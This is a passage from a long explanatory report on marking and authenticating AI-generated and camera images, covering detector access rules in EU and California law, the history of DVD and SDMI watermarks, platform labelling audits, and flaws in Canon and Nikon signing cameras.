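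The Act lets a provider place reasonable limits on access in response to "demonstrable risks to the security or integrity" of its generative AI system. This wording doesn't mention the watermark or the detector, but a provider would probably argue that the marking function is part of the system. Twenty-five years of research on oracles should be enough to demonstrate a risk.

Under the EU Code, the public must have access to the detector wherever people may encounter the content, except for text watermarks. Signatories may supply the detector as a public specification, a downloadable program or an online service. An online service is the safest option for a watermark with a secret key, because the provider can watch for abuse. A downloaded program lets users make unlimited queries in private, yet the Code encourages signatories who choose this option to make the program run on most devices.

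Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations must get free access with no limit on the number of requests. The second draft did not include this requirement. The final text still encourages rate limits but appears to rule them out for these groups. It also keeps a general duty to protect access with good cybersecurity practice where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks. A provider could meet this duty by checking who its users are, but the Code does not define an "independent researcher", and an attacker might well claim to be one.

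Freshfields notes that the final text also lets smaller providers charge for heavy use of their detectors. The fee is meant to cover costs, but it would also discourage large numbers of queries. Providers with a million or more monthly users, whose marks are the most worth attacking, cannot charge.

| | California | EU Code, second draft | EU Code, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on requests | Allowed if reasonable and needed for security | Required | Encouraged, but apparently not for named groups |
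| Publicly readable watermark | Not required | Required for audio, images and video | One of four options |
| Copied marks | No specific test | Listed among attacks to assess | Listed among attacks to assess |

The second draft treated public marks more as the research did. It paired a publicly readable watermark, which would name the provider and help to find lost metadata, with a secure one that would establish that the content came from AI. Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that this public mark "cannot provide security guarantees" and exempted it from the requirements on deliberate attacks. A forged public mark would send the insurer to the wrong company's detector, which would find nothing, so the damage would be limited as long as nobody treated the public mark as proof.

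The final text calls the public mark a "signpost" and lists it as one of four ways for signatories to make their detectors work together. The others include a standard way of passing queries between detectors and a shared detection service. There was a technical argument for the change, since Young and colleagues observe that detection errors increase when a file carries too many watermarks. But companies can now choose an option without a public mark. The final text also omits the statement about security guarantees, so the Code does not tell people who read a signpost in a picture that it is easy to fake.

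The final text still lists copying among the attacks that signatories should consider, so it reflects the lesson of 2000. It no longer lists "amortisation" attacks, in which someone does the hard work once and reuses the result with little extra effort. One example is a secret learned from a detector, which could help against every file marked with the same key. The list is only illustrative, so a careful signatory would test for such attacks anyway.

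### Open or restricted access

In the Microsoft study, Young and colleagues warned about oracle attacks five months before the EU published its Code. They consider extra safeguards "necessary" before a company opens a watermark detector to the public, and suggest several watermarks or unique keys. A company that uses several watermarks can let the public detector read one and keep another in reserve. If it uses different keys for different groups of files, what an attacker learns about one group is of little use on the next. They also advise companies to be ready to switch to a new watermarking method if someone breaks into their systems.

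These safeguards can increase false positives. A detector that doesn't know which key applies must try them all, and each attempt could produce a false positive. With 1,000 keys and a false positive rate of one in a million for each, the overall rate rises to about one in 1,000.

A company could avoid the leak almost entirely by keeping the detector to itself, but then nobody else could check for the mark. The EU Code counts a marking system as effective when people can access and understand detection results, so a secret detector doesn't qualify, however secure it is. If a defamatory image appears to come from the company's model, the company has an interest in finding no mark, and outsiders couldn't check its answer. Researchers couldn't measure the detector's error rates either.

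Limiting detector access to journalists and fact-checkers is a reasonable compromise when results are easy to misread, and the Code does this for text. For images, the same limit would exclude the insurer and most people who receive a suspicious picture and have no journalist to ask. The public therefore has a good claim to a simple answer about images from a detector on the provider's servers, with probability scores only for users whose identity the provider has checked. The final Code makes this easier than the second draft did, because it no longer requires that users be given an indication of confidence wherever feasible.

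Google moved in roughly this direction with SynthID. In May 2025 it announced a web portal that showed which parts of a file were most likely to carry the mark, and it admitted journalists, media professionals and researchers from a waiting list. In November 2025 it let anyone ask its Gemini app whether an image carried a SynthID mark, so the public got a simpler answer than the experts. Google has published its text watermarking method so that other developers can use it with their own keys, but it keeps the keys for its own products secret. As a signatory of the EU Code, Google must now also give the named groups unlimited requests.

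Meta has been more open with its research watermarks. In 2024 it published the trained detector for AudioSeal, a speech watermark, so anyone can run it without a query limit. AudioSeal's developers found that their most effective attacks used the detector's internal values. Publishing the detector helps researchers compare methods, but if a company relied on the published version to catch fraud, a fraudster could use the same detector to develop attacks.

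A provider that runs its own detector can look for signs of an oracle attack, such as one user submitting hundreds of near-identical pictures. The EU Code's privacy rules complicate this because signatories must delete submitted content immediately after the check and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. The second draft expressly allowed them to keep privacy-preserving perceptual hashes of submitted files, which would reveal repeated tests of the same picture. The final text doesn't say whether such hashes still count as minimal data.

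## Getting players and platforms to act on a mark

An AI picture usually reaches people through apps and websites that the company behind the image generator does not control. A mark in the picture has no effect there unless software checks for it and acts on the result. Film studios and record companies faced the same problem in the late 1990s. They could mark every disc they sold, but they needed manufacturers to build players and recorders that checked for the mark and acted on it.

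### Two alliances and the DVD

Studios encrypted their DVDs, and a manufacturer needed a licence to build a player that could decrypt them. The proposed watermark was meant for copies made after decryption. A film would carry a mark meaning "never copy", and a recorder that detected it would not record the film. A player would not play an unencrypted disc that carried the mark, because the studio had sold the film only in encrypted form, so the disc had to be a copy.

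The Copy Protection Technical Working Group, a forum for film, electronics and computer companies, called for watermark proposals in 1997. By 1999, IBM, NEC, Hitachi, Pioneer and Sony were backing a system called Galaxy, while Philips, Macrovision and Digimarc were backing a competing system called Millennium. A player built for one system could not read the other's mark. The two alliances combined their proposals in 2001, but by then people owned tens of millions of players without a detector, and the watermark never became a requirement for DVD players.

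Manufacturers had little reason to hurry to add detectors. A detector raised the cost of a machine, and its only effect for the buyer was that the machine refused discs a competitor's would play. On a computer, someone could also hide the mark from a detector in the disc drive by scrambling the film before the drive examined it and unscrambling it on the way to the screen.

### The Secure Digital Music Initiative

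The record industry tried to reach agreement while portable music players were still new. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), launched in December 1998, eventually included nearly 200 record, electronics and computer companies. The group planned two phases. The first players would accept all music but check for a trigger mark. Once that mark appeared in new releases, players would prompt their owners to upgrade to software that rejected pirated copies.

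In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to attack six technologies it was considering for the second phase, and offered up to $10,000 for each successful attack. Four were watermarks, and the other two were meant to authenticate the contents of an album. For each watermark, entrants received one song with and without the mark, and a second song only with the mark. They had about three weeks to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound. They had no description of the method and no detector, but they could submit entries to a website that tested them and reported the result.

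Edward Felten's team, from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, reported that the website had accepted their attacks on all four watermarks. They learned a good deal about each method by comparing the two versions of the first song. One mark consisted of faint echoes, and the team found a patent on a similar technique from a company that had since become part of Verance, which supplied SDMI's first-phase watermark. The team could not properly assess the two album technologies with the material SDMI provided. SDMI objected that an attack counted only if the music still sounded good in formal listening tests. The team never claimed the prize, which would have required them to keep their methods confidential.

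They planned to present their paper at the Information Hiding Workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. Earlier that month Matthew Oppenheim, an executive of the US record industry's trade association who also acted for SDMI, wrote to Felten that publication could lead to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that, among other things, bans technology for circumventing copy protection. The team withdrew the paper and later sued for the right to publish it. The industry said it had never intended to take them to court, and the team presented the paper at another conference that August. A federal judge dismissed their lawsuit in November, so no court decided whether the DMCA applied to such research.

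By then SDMI had stopped work. In May 2001 its members announced that they could not agree on any combination of the proposed technologies. The successful attacks probably made agreement harder, but stronger watermarks would not have removed the commercial problem. Shops already sold MP3 players without detectors, and in 1999 a federal appeals court had ruled that the Rio, one of the first such players, fell outside an older law requiring copy controls in digital audio recorders. People also owned billions of unmarked CDs, so few would buy a new player that rejected unmarked music. New players therefore had to accept it, and anyone who removed the mark from a song had a file that every player would accept.

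*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) identifies much the same weakness in Content Credentials. Removing them is pointless only if viewers distrust files without them, and that distrust makes sense only if most genuine files carry them.

### The broadcast flag

American television companies sought a legal requirement instead. The broadcast flag was a short piece of data in a digital television signal, not a watermark, and receivers that detected it were supposed to prevent viewers from redistributing the programme over the internet. In November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission ordered manufacturers to make new receivers enforce this restriction from July 2005.

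Libraries and consumer groups challenged the order, and a federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in May 2005, two months before the deadline. The judges held that Congress had given the Commission power over the transmission of signals but not over what a machine does with a programme it has already received. Congress never granted that power, and the Commission deleted the rule in 2011. The flag might also have failed technically, since a receiver could ignore it.

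Barni and colleagues blame the slow adoption of early watermarks on a public backlash against copy protection and on marketing that oversold watermarks as a complete answer to piracy. Both probably contributed. But even if watermarks had been popular and modestly advertised, manufacturers would still have had to pay for a feature that mainly benefited someone else.

### Where marks worked

Digital cinema avoided this problem. In 2005 the Hollywood studios' joint specification for digital projection required cinema equipment to add an invisible 35-bit mark to every film it showed. Sixteen bits record the time in 15-minute steps, which is enough to cover a year. The other 19 identify the equipment, with about 524,000 possible values. If a camcorder copy appears online, the studio can read the mark to find out where and when someone filmed it.

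Cinemas accepted the requirement because they needed the films, and the studios helped pay for the new projectors. No device in the viewer's home has to look for the mark, and pirates have no detector to test their copies on. Similar marks trace leaks from streaming services, but Barni and colleagues report that pirates blend several subscribers' copies of the same live broadcast to obscure the mark, and that defenders have had to adopt codes that survive blending.

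Audience measurement works because nearly everyone involved wants the mark to be found. Nielsen in North America and Médiamétrie in France detect inaudible codes in radio and television audio, and broadcasters depend on the resulting ratings to sell advertising. Around 2015, some American radio stations bought a device called Voltair to make their codes easier to detect.

SDMI had chosen Verance's watermark for its first phase, but the company had more success with Cinavia, a mark in film soundtracks. Manufacturers need a licence to build players that decrypt Blu-ray discs, and since February 2012 the licence has required new players to detect Cinavia. If a player finds the cinema version of the mark in a home copy, it stops the film or mutes the sound. The requirement applies only to those who need the licence, so free video software on a computer can ignore the mark.

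Many banknotes carry a pattern of small circles that colour photocopiers detect. Markus Kuhn, who wrote StirMark, noticed it in 2002 and named it the EURion constellation. Central banks also supply software companies with a separate detector in a sealed module. Adobe added it to Photoshop in 2003, which has since blocked users from opening scans of many banknotes. Few companies make colour copiers or professional image editors, and none wants a reputation for helping counterfeiters.

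In all four cases, whoever wanted the mark could reward or put pressure on a fairly small number of companies. Control of the detector varied more, since studios and ratings companies keep theirs private, while anyone can buy a Blu-ray player or open a scan in Photoshop and learn what gets past the detector. Cinavia and the banknote detectors are still useful because they are mainly meant to stop casual copying, but an insurer dealing with a fraudulent driver needs something stronger.

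### Who marks AI images

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators chosen from search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They made at least two pictures with each generator, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They inspected the metadata, ran the watermark detectors they could obtain and read the companies' documentation.

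Only 19 of the 50 systems (38%) used a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. Metadata was the most common method, used by 12 systems, while eight used an invisible watermark. The count may be slightly low, since a company could have used a watermark without disclosing it. The test also took place more than a year before Article 50(2) applied, so it measured what companies did voluntarily.

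Eight of the ten companies that ran their own model in their own product marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that the large companies did so out of self-interest. Many also run a search engine or a media platform, and training new models on AI output can make the models worse, so these companies benefit from being able to recognise it. Small apps don't have this incentive. Several offered to remove the visible AI label for customers on a paid plan, which gave them a financial reason to leave images unmarked.

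The market resembled Blu-ray and banknotes in one respect, because a few model makers could in principle have marked the output of many products. Most of the apps that named their underlying model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. But Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find the open-source watermark associated with those models in many of the apps built on them. The EU Code leaves this opportunity largely unused, because it encourages model-level marking but does not require it.

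Legal duties did not produce immediate compliance either. In August 2026 Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 AI companies whose traffic exceeded the threshold in California's law. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, although the law had just begun to require one. Among the other six, only one company's detector recognised all the test images from that company's own generator.

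### What platforms do with marks

Most people would see the result of a mark on a platform. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, that say they look for marks embedded in uploads. Journalists and researchers have checked these claims by posting AI-generated files and waiting for a label.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) used one clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Indicator ran a much larger test in October 2025 and repeated it in March 2026 with files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues posted 17 files from ten generators in September 2026 and checked for labels after 24 hours.

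| Test | Posts | Platforms | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 | 5 | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Files from a set of more than 200 | 5 | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 | 4 | 36 (61%) |

The tests used different files and platforms, so the rising figures measure progress only roughly. The change at Instagram is still hard to dismiss, since it labelled 15 of 105 images in March and 14 of 17 files in September.

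In September, 15 of the 17 files carried a mark that free tools could detect, so most of the remaining failures were failures to read an existing mark. All four platforms labelled the files from Google's Gemini. TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's two files, and YouTube did not label OpenAI's video, although these files carried Content Credentials, which both platforms say they read.

IPTC, a standards body for the news media, explained the same pattern in the March results. Meta's generator used ordinary photo metadata to record that an image came from AI, while OpenAI and Google used a C2PA manifest. Instagram appeared to read only the photo metadata, and LinkedIn only the manifest. Pinterest read both but missed Google's images, because Google used a different version of the C2PA specification from OpenAI. Unlike Galaxy and Millennium, which were open rivals, Google, Meta, Microsoft and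 OpenAI all sat on C2PA's steering committee, yet their products still could not reliably read one another's output.

Platforms also remove marks. The Washington Post found that all eight had stripped the Content Credentials from its clip, so viewers could not check them. Only YouTube labelled the clip, in a description that viewers had to open. In the 2026 test, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts where they could and found that most of the metadata was missing again, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own tools look for had generally survived.

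They also examined what ordinary users see. From 10,722 public posts found with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "deepfake", they took a random sample of 500 and judged each by eye. Only 33% of the posts they considered deepfakes had a platform label, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. This figure is less certain than the upload results because experts can misjudge a picture and the researchers' definition of a deepfake also covered realistic scenes made without AI. Some of the files may also never have carried a mark. Even so, the figure is probably closer to a viewer's experience than the result of a test with freshly marked files.

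Platforms have commercial reasons to be slow to label AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with posts labelled as AI, and platforms sell engagement to advertisers. The public and insurers benefit from the labels but don't pay platforms for them.

### Duties for platforms

From 1 January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, will require large platforms to check the content they distribute for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. The rules cover social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. If platforms find such data, they must tell users that it exists, name the AI system or camera involved, and let users inspect the details. They also may not knowingly strip the data or its digital signature, as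 far as technically feasible.

These duties address most of the problems the audits found, because they apply to the few companies that have to look for the mark. California's legislature also imposed the duty itself, which avoids the weakness that defeated the broadcast flag, a rule made by a regulator with doubtful powers.

However, the wording fits signed metadata much better than watermarks. Google's SynthID, for example, is a proprietary mark, and a platform could argue that it follows no specification of the required kind. If that argument succeeded, someone could remove a picture's metadata before uploading it, and the platform would not have to look for the watermark. The penalty is also small for a large company. At $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation, a platform in breach for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million, unless a court counted every mishandled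 post as its own violation.

The EU's rules for platforms are less specific. According to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), the Commission's draft guidelines generally did not treat a platform that merely hosts other people's AI content as a deployer with labelling duties under the AI Act. The EU Code encourages platform operators that sign it to preserve metadata, but doesn't require them to. Its second draft also encouraged them to preserve other marks.

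The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and other public interests. The law lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one measure to consider, but a platform can argue that it reduced the risk in another way. Fines for breaches can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, far more than in California.

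Legal duties therefore supply only part of the incentive that copy control lacked. They give companies the strongest incentive to mark content. Failing to do so can bring a fine of 3% of turnover, a threat that record companies could not make against the makers of MP3 players. Signing the EU Code has also had a practical benefit since July 2026, when the Commission and the member states' AI Board found it adequate. *Watermarking* (2026) quotes the Commission's guidelines, which call the Code "the only Union-wide recognised practical framework" for demonstrating compliance. The incentive to look for marks is weaker, and it is weakest for watermarks, the marks most likely to survive an upload.

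*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 does not require companies to test their marks under a shared protocol or have them independently audited. A company could therefore comply by using a mark that few others can read.

### Four routes to a shared answer

An insurer or platform checking a picture of unknown origin might have to query all 103 signatories to the provider section of the EU Code, and each extra detector raises the risk of a false alarm.

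The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027, in at least one of four ways:

- **A standard access method.** Providers' detectors accept queries in a common format, so that one tool can send a file to the relevant detectors and interpret their replies.
- **A signpost.** A publicly readable mark in the file indicates which company's detector to use.
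- **A shared detector.** A group of signatories runs one service that recognises output from all of them, and any other signatory can join.
- **An equivalent.** Signatories can use another solution that achieves comparable interoperability.

None of these routes requires companies to agree on one watermark, the step at which the DVD alliances failed. A company can keep its own method and key secret and still answer other people's queries.

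The routes solve different parts of the problem. A signpost reduces 103 queries to one, but it works only if it is still in the file. A standard access method doesn't need a signpost, but without one the tool may have to query every provider. A shared detector covers only its members. If Google chose a signpost, OpenAI a shared detector and a smaller company the access method, each could meet the deadline, but the insurer would still need software that handled all three. The Code partly addresses this by requiring that shared detectors be able to work with other detection solutions and that tools built on the standard access method support signposts.

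In the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues wanted signatories to help develop a single interface that would run on an ordinary computer and give access to every provider's detector. The Commission was to assess whether an EU-wide version was feasible. The final text makes building a similar interface optional for companies. Freshfields nevertheless considers the final interoperability duty stricter overall, presumably because it has a fixed date.

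The Code treats signed metadata as a solved problem because a standard already exists, but the March audit found that companies nominally sharing that standard still failed to read each other's files. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) also notes that nothing guarantees that platforms will add every provider's detector. The February deadline will make the detectors easier to use, but it applies to AI providers, and the Code only encourages them to work with platforms to build in detection.

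### Permission to attack a mark

Researchers can learn how well a mark resists removal only by trying to remove it, as the SDMI challenge showed. Young and colleagues call for continuing red-teaming of provenance methods, in which friendly testers attack them. The threat to Felten's team is a reason to ask whether today's rules protect such testing.

The second draft of the EU Code required signatories to ban their users from removing marks, but exempted removal "for the purpose of benchmarking the security of a marking solution". The ban in the final text covers only metadata, and Bontcheva and colleagues exempt legitimate purposes such as security audits and research. For metadata, this exemption is at least as broad as the draft's. The final Code doesn't require a ban on removing watermarks, which entrants in BOWS and the NeurIPS contest attacked, so it includes no exception for removing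 them. A company that forbids watermark removal in its own terms of use can therefore apply the ban to researchers too.

The Code's bar on marketing circumvention tools has no research exception. A university that has not signed can publish its attack software without breaching the Code. The position is less clear for signatories such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose researchers study attacks on watermarks. EU product law usually uses the phrase "make available on the market" only for commercial activity, but commercial activity can include giving a product away. A research release would probably be safe, though a cautious company lawyer might still advise against it.

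In the United States, the part of the DMCA that worried Felten's team protects technology that controls access to copyrighted works or prevents copying. A mark that only identifies a picture as AI-generated does neither, so removing it probably falls outside that part of the law. Another section bans removing copyright information, but only when the person removing it knows or has reason to know that this will assist infringement. The DMCA's exceptions for encryption research and security testing are narrow, and they were already in the law when SDMI threatened Felten.

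Researchers who test generative AI for bias and other flaws asked for their own DMCA exemption, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. The US Copyright Office had advised that their difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control over access to their services, which an exemption would not change. An exemption would also not stop a company from closing the account of someone studying watermarks.

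China's labelling measures forbid anyone from "maliciously" removing or forging the required labels, or from supplying tools for doing so. A researcher could argue that a security test is not malicious, but the measures contain no explicit exception.

Audits of platforms depend on similar tolerance. The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to certain public data, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the platforms' official research interfaces left out the AI labels. They had to collect the posts with automated browsers and scraping software, which platforms' terms commonly prohibit. The EU Code does protect one kind of outside test by giving researchers unlimited access to detectors. It also encourages companies to take part in red-teaming and lets them invite independent experts, but the companies decide whom to invite.

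## Cameras that sign their photographs

An insurer could also ask for proof that a camera took a claim photo. If the driver's phone signed the photo when it was taken, the insurer would need only a way to check the signature, not access to any AI company's detector. An honest driver would have good reason to leave the signature in place.

Engineers worked out most of this idea before digital cameras were common. Friedman (1993) described a camera that signs every file it produces in *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images*, a patent application from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He said its uses included insurance claims, legal evidence and intelligence gathering.

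### Hash, sign, verify

Friedman's method has three steps:

1. The camera computes a cryptographic hash of the image file, a short number that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes.
2. A secure chip in the camera encrypts the hash with a private key. The result is the signature, which the camera stores alongside the picture.
3. Anyone who receives both files computes the hash again, uses the camera's public key to recover the original hash from the signature, and compares the two.

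An example with small numbers shows why the public key is safe to give away. Suppose the manufacturer picks the prime numbers 3 and 11. It publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3, and puts the matching private exponent, 7, in the camera. If the photo's hash is 4, the chip raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The insurer raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash.

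If the driver retouches the door and the hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. To sign the new version, he needs the private number. He could work it out here because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11, but factoring is impractical when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

Friedman (1994) explained in *The trustworthy digital camera* that the mathematics came from secure email. With a camera, unlike email, the person holding the private key may be the one who wants to cheat, so much of Friedman's patent application is about keys. He wanted the private key inside a chip that nobody could read after it left the factory. Each camera would have its own key, so that one leak would not discredit the other cameras. The manufacturer would ideally destroy its copy of each private key. It would also publish up-to-date lists of valid public keys, to expose forgers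 who signed pictures with keys of their own.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since someone or something with the private key signed it. If the key has never left the camera, and the camera signs only its own pictures, the file came from that camera. The signature does not prove anything about the scene in front of the lens. A driver could display an AI-generated picture of a dent on a good screen and photograph it, and the camera would give the photograph a genuine signature. Photographing a screen in this way also defeats sensor noise matching.

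Friedman expected something like this. He proposed adding a border to each picture with the date, light level, aperture and focusing distance, all covered by the signature. An examiner would be suspicious of a picture focused at 40 centimetres if the car in it appeared to be several metres away. This clue would be much less useful if the screen were large and further from the camera. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a current commercial service, checks that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. This check works only for still photographs, and it cannot help if the driver dents the door himself with a hammer. Friedman accepted that people would always be able to lie with misleading captions and camera angles.

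The time and place of a photograph are harder to prove than its integrity, because the camera's owner controls its surroundings and may be able to reset its clock. Friedman suggested a clock with its own battery, and a chip that would fill the date field with Xs if the clock failed. In *An Authenticated Camera*, Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (1996) developed protocols for proving which camera took a picture, when and where, which required the camera to contact a base station before and after a series of pictures. These contacts can bracket the time of a photograph without relying on the camera's clock alone, but the method is of little use to a photographer without a connection.

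### The Canon and Nikon systems

Canon and Nikon later sold image verification with their more expensive cameras. Canon's customers included the Associated Press, and Nikon marketed its system to police forces, news agencies and insurance companies.

In November 2010 the Russian security company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted signing keys from Canon cameras and used them to sign altered pictures. One showed an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the Moon. According to ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010), Canon's verification kit accepted the forgeries as original.

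Computerworld reported at the time that the company's analyst, Dmitry Sklyarov, had recovered keys from ten models. In the second version of Canon's system, all cameras of the same model shared one key, so anyone who extracted the key from one camera could forge pictures from all of them. Canon also used an HMAC, a code that requires the same secret key to check a picture as to sign it. Friedman's design avoids this weakness by using a separate public key for checking.

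ElcomSoft said that Canon could not fix cameras it had already sold. For future models, Sklyarov recommended blocking third-party software and using a separate chip that would never expose the key. Friedman had proposed such a chip 17 years earlier.

Canon confirmed the substance of the finding by ElcomSoft, which sells forensic software and stood to gain from the publicity. In a notice to American customers, *Information Regarding Original Data Security and Original Data Verification Kits*, Canon acknowledges that its products could wrongly verify retouched pictures as authentic. It gives contact details for customer support but offers no repair. ElcomSoft told Computerworld that it had tried several times to warn Canon about three months before the announcement, and got no response until a senior manager eventually acknowledged the message.

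Nikon was no quicker to respond. ElcomSoft (2011) reported in April that it had extracted the signing key from a Nikon camera, that the flaw affected nine models, and that Nikon had given no meaningful response. The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* (2011) reproduces a notice that Nikon's American branch had issued by early July. In it, Nikon confirmed only that other websites had reported a vulnerability, and gave a telephone number for questions.

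Japan's IT promotion agency, IPA, certified Canon's system in August 2007 under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products, at the second-lowest of seven assurance levels. IPA revoked the certificate on 1 July 2011, seven months after ElcomSoft's announcement. The certified camera, the EOS-1D Mark III, was not among Sklyarov's ten models, but the system's design let outsiders recover the key in other Canon cameras.

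### What C2PA adds

A camera that follows the C2PA standard still hashes and signs each photograph, but the standard also sets rules for deciding whose signatures to trust. The camera puts the hash in a manifest, with details such as the device and the time of capture, and signs the whole manifest with its private key. It also attaches a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms that the key belongs to a particular product or organisation. Web browsers rely on the same arrangement to check that a website belongs to its supposed owner.

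Validation software looks for a manifest and checks that the signature is valid and that the certificate leads back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. It also compares the hash in the manifest with a new hash of the picture. If a camera proves insecure, the authority can revoke its certificate. Canon had no equivalent, and withdrawing a key shared by a whole model would have discredited every photograph from that model.

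C2PA also makes honest editing possible. Cropping a picture invalidates the signature in Friedman's scheme, but under C2PA the editing program can add its own manifest and keep the camera's manifest as part of the history. Kherraz (2025) argues for signing at capture in *On-Device Watermarking*, but admits that one "edit" in a chain could replace the whole photograph with a generated one. To detect this, the insurer would have to compare the first picture in the chain with the last.

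In 2025 the coalition launched a conformance programme that certifies cameras and other products that create manifests, the software that validates them, and the authorities that issue certificates. A public register lists those that pass. From version 2.3 of the standard, certificates can also record the signing device's security level. Young and colleagues welcome these levels but point out that nobody has settled how to show them to viewers. One platform might hide manifests with a low security level while another displays them as usual, so the same photograph could look trustworthy on one site and appear to have no credentials on another.

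### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon returned to image authentication on 27 August 2025, when a firmware update brought C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Nikon aimed the service at media organisations and others whose work requires a high level of trust. Eight days later the company confirmed a flaw and suspended the service.

The photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. He first obtained a valid signature for an image from a Z6III that had no certificate, and later for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera used its own key correctly, but on image data it should have rejected, and nobody reported that the key had leaked.

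PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the email that Nikon sent to registered users that September. The company apologised and said it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. It wrote that the credentials on the affected images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". These included the credentials of photographers who had done nothing wrong. The flaw had existed since the launch, so there were no earlier pictures that Nikon could still vouch for.

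The forgeries still passed validation after the suspension and the revocation. A photographer who had installed a certificate could keep signing pictures as long as the camera never connected to Nikon's cloud service, which would have removed the certificate. The common validation tools could check for revoked certificates but did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on for everyone. The German technology site heise online reported, in *Photo news*, that other verification sites continued to accept the falsified images.

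Set against Friedman's advice, the two generations of cameras compare as follows:

| Friedman's advice, 1993 | Canon, 2010 | Nikon Z6III, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the private key unreadable | ElcomSoft recovered keys from ten models | No report of a recovered key |
| Give each camera its own key | One key per model in the second version | Users requested a certificate and loaded it onto their camera |
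| Distribute current lists of valid keys | Users depended on Canon's own checking kit | Nikon revoked certificates, but common tools didn't check |

Nikon and C2PA had learned a good deal from 2010. Nikon responded within days, told customers plainly what they could no longer rely on, and had a way to withdraw trust. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could once it knew about the flaw.

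Two weaknesses remained. A revocation does little good if the people checking pictures never learn of it, and this problem was foreseeable because web browsers have struggled for years to check reliably for revoked website certificates. The other weakness was the Z6III's control over what it signed, which needed to be as strong as the protection of its key. The advice of 1993 and most of the advice of 2010 had concentrated on protecting the key. Horshack found the flaw so soon after launch, which suggests that Nikon hadn't tested the feature hard enough against someone trying to cheat.

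The repair has been slow. Nikon's authenticity service was still disabled in August 2026, a year after its launch, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

### The owner of the device as the attacker

Four months after the revocation, Young and colleagues at Microsoft generalised the problem to conventional offline devices, such as cameras without a connection. They concluded that high-confidence results "aren't feasible" when such a device adds the provenance information. By high confidence they mean that a checker can verify both what a manifest states about a file's origin and editing and that nobody has changed the file since.

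Their reasoning depends on who controls the machine. When an AI company signs pictures in its own data centre, its administrators want the system to work properly, and an attacker has to break in. The owner of a personal computer, however, can replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the private key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using that key to sign something false. The Z6III failed in a similar way with its key still safely inside.

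Young and colleagues recommend storing the key in a secure enclave, a part of the processor walled off from the rest of the device and its owner. The program that assembles and signs the manifest would also run there. The manufacturer must still protect the route from the sensor to the enclave, or an attacker could feed in a false picture.

Phones are closest to meeting these conditions. Android and iOS can detect when an owner has bypassed the built-in protections and produce cryptographic evidence that the expected software is running unmodified. In September 2025 Google announced that the camera app on its Pixel 10 phones had reached the higher of C2PA's two security levels at the time. Expensive cameras for the news media may contain suitable chips, and The Phoblographer reports that Leica builds a dedicated one into its cameras. Personal computers are the hardest to secure because most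 programs on them would need extensive redesign.

Microsoft sells cloud computing, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that signing is most reliable in the cloud, but the Nikon incident supports its technical argument. The finding also concerns conventional devices and doesn't rule out reliable signing on well-designed ones. Young and colleagues want secure offline signing to become widely available, since online services are neither feasible nor desirable in many high-risk situations. For example, a photographer can't use a signing server in a city whose government has shut down the internet.

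### California's duty on capture devices

California's AI Transparency Act will bring signing cameras, or similar devices, to a much larger market. It covers devices that can record photographs, sound or video, including phones and voice recorders, if they are produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. Manufacturers must let users embed hidden provenance data in what they record.

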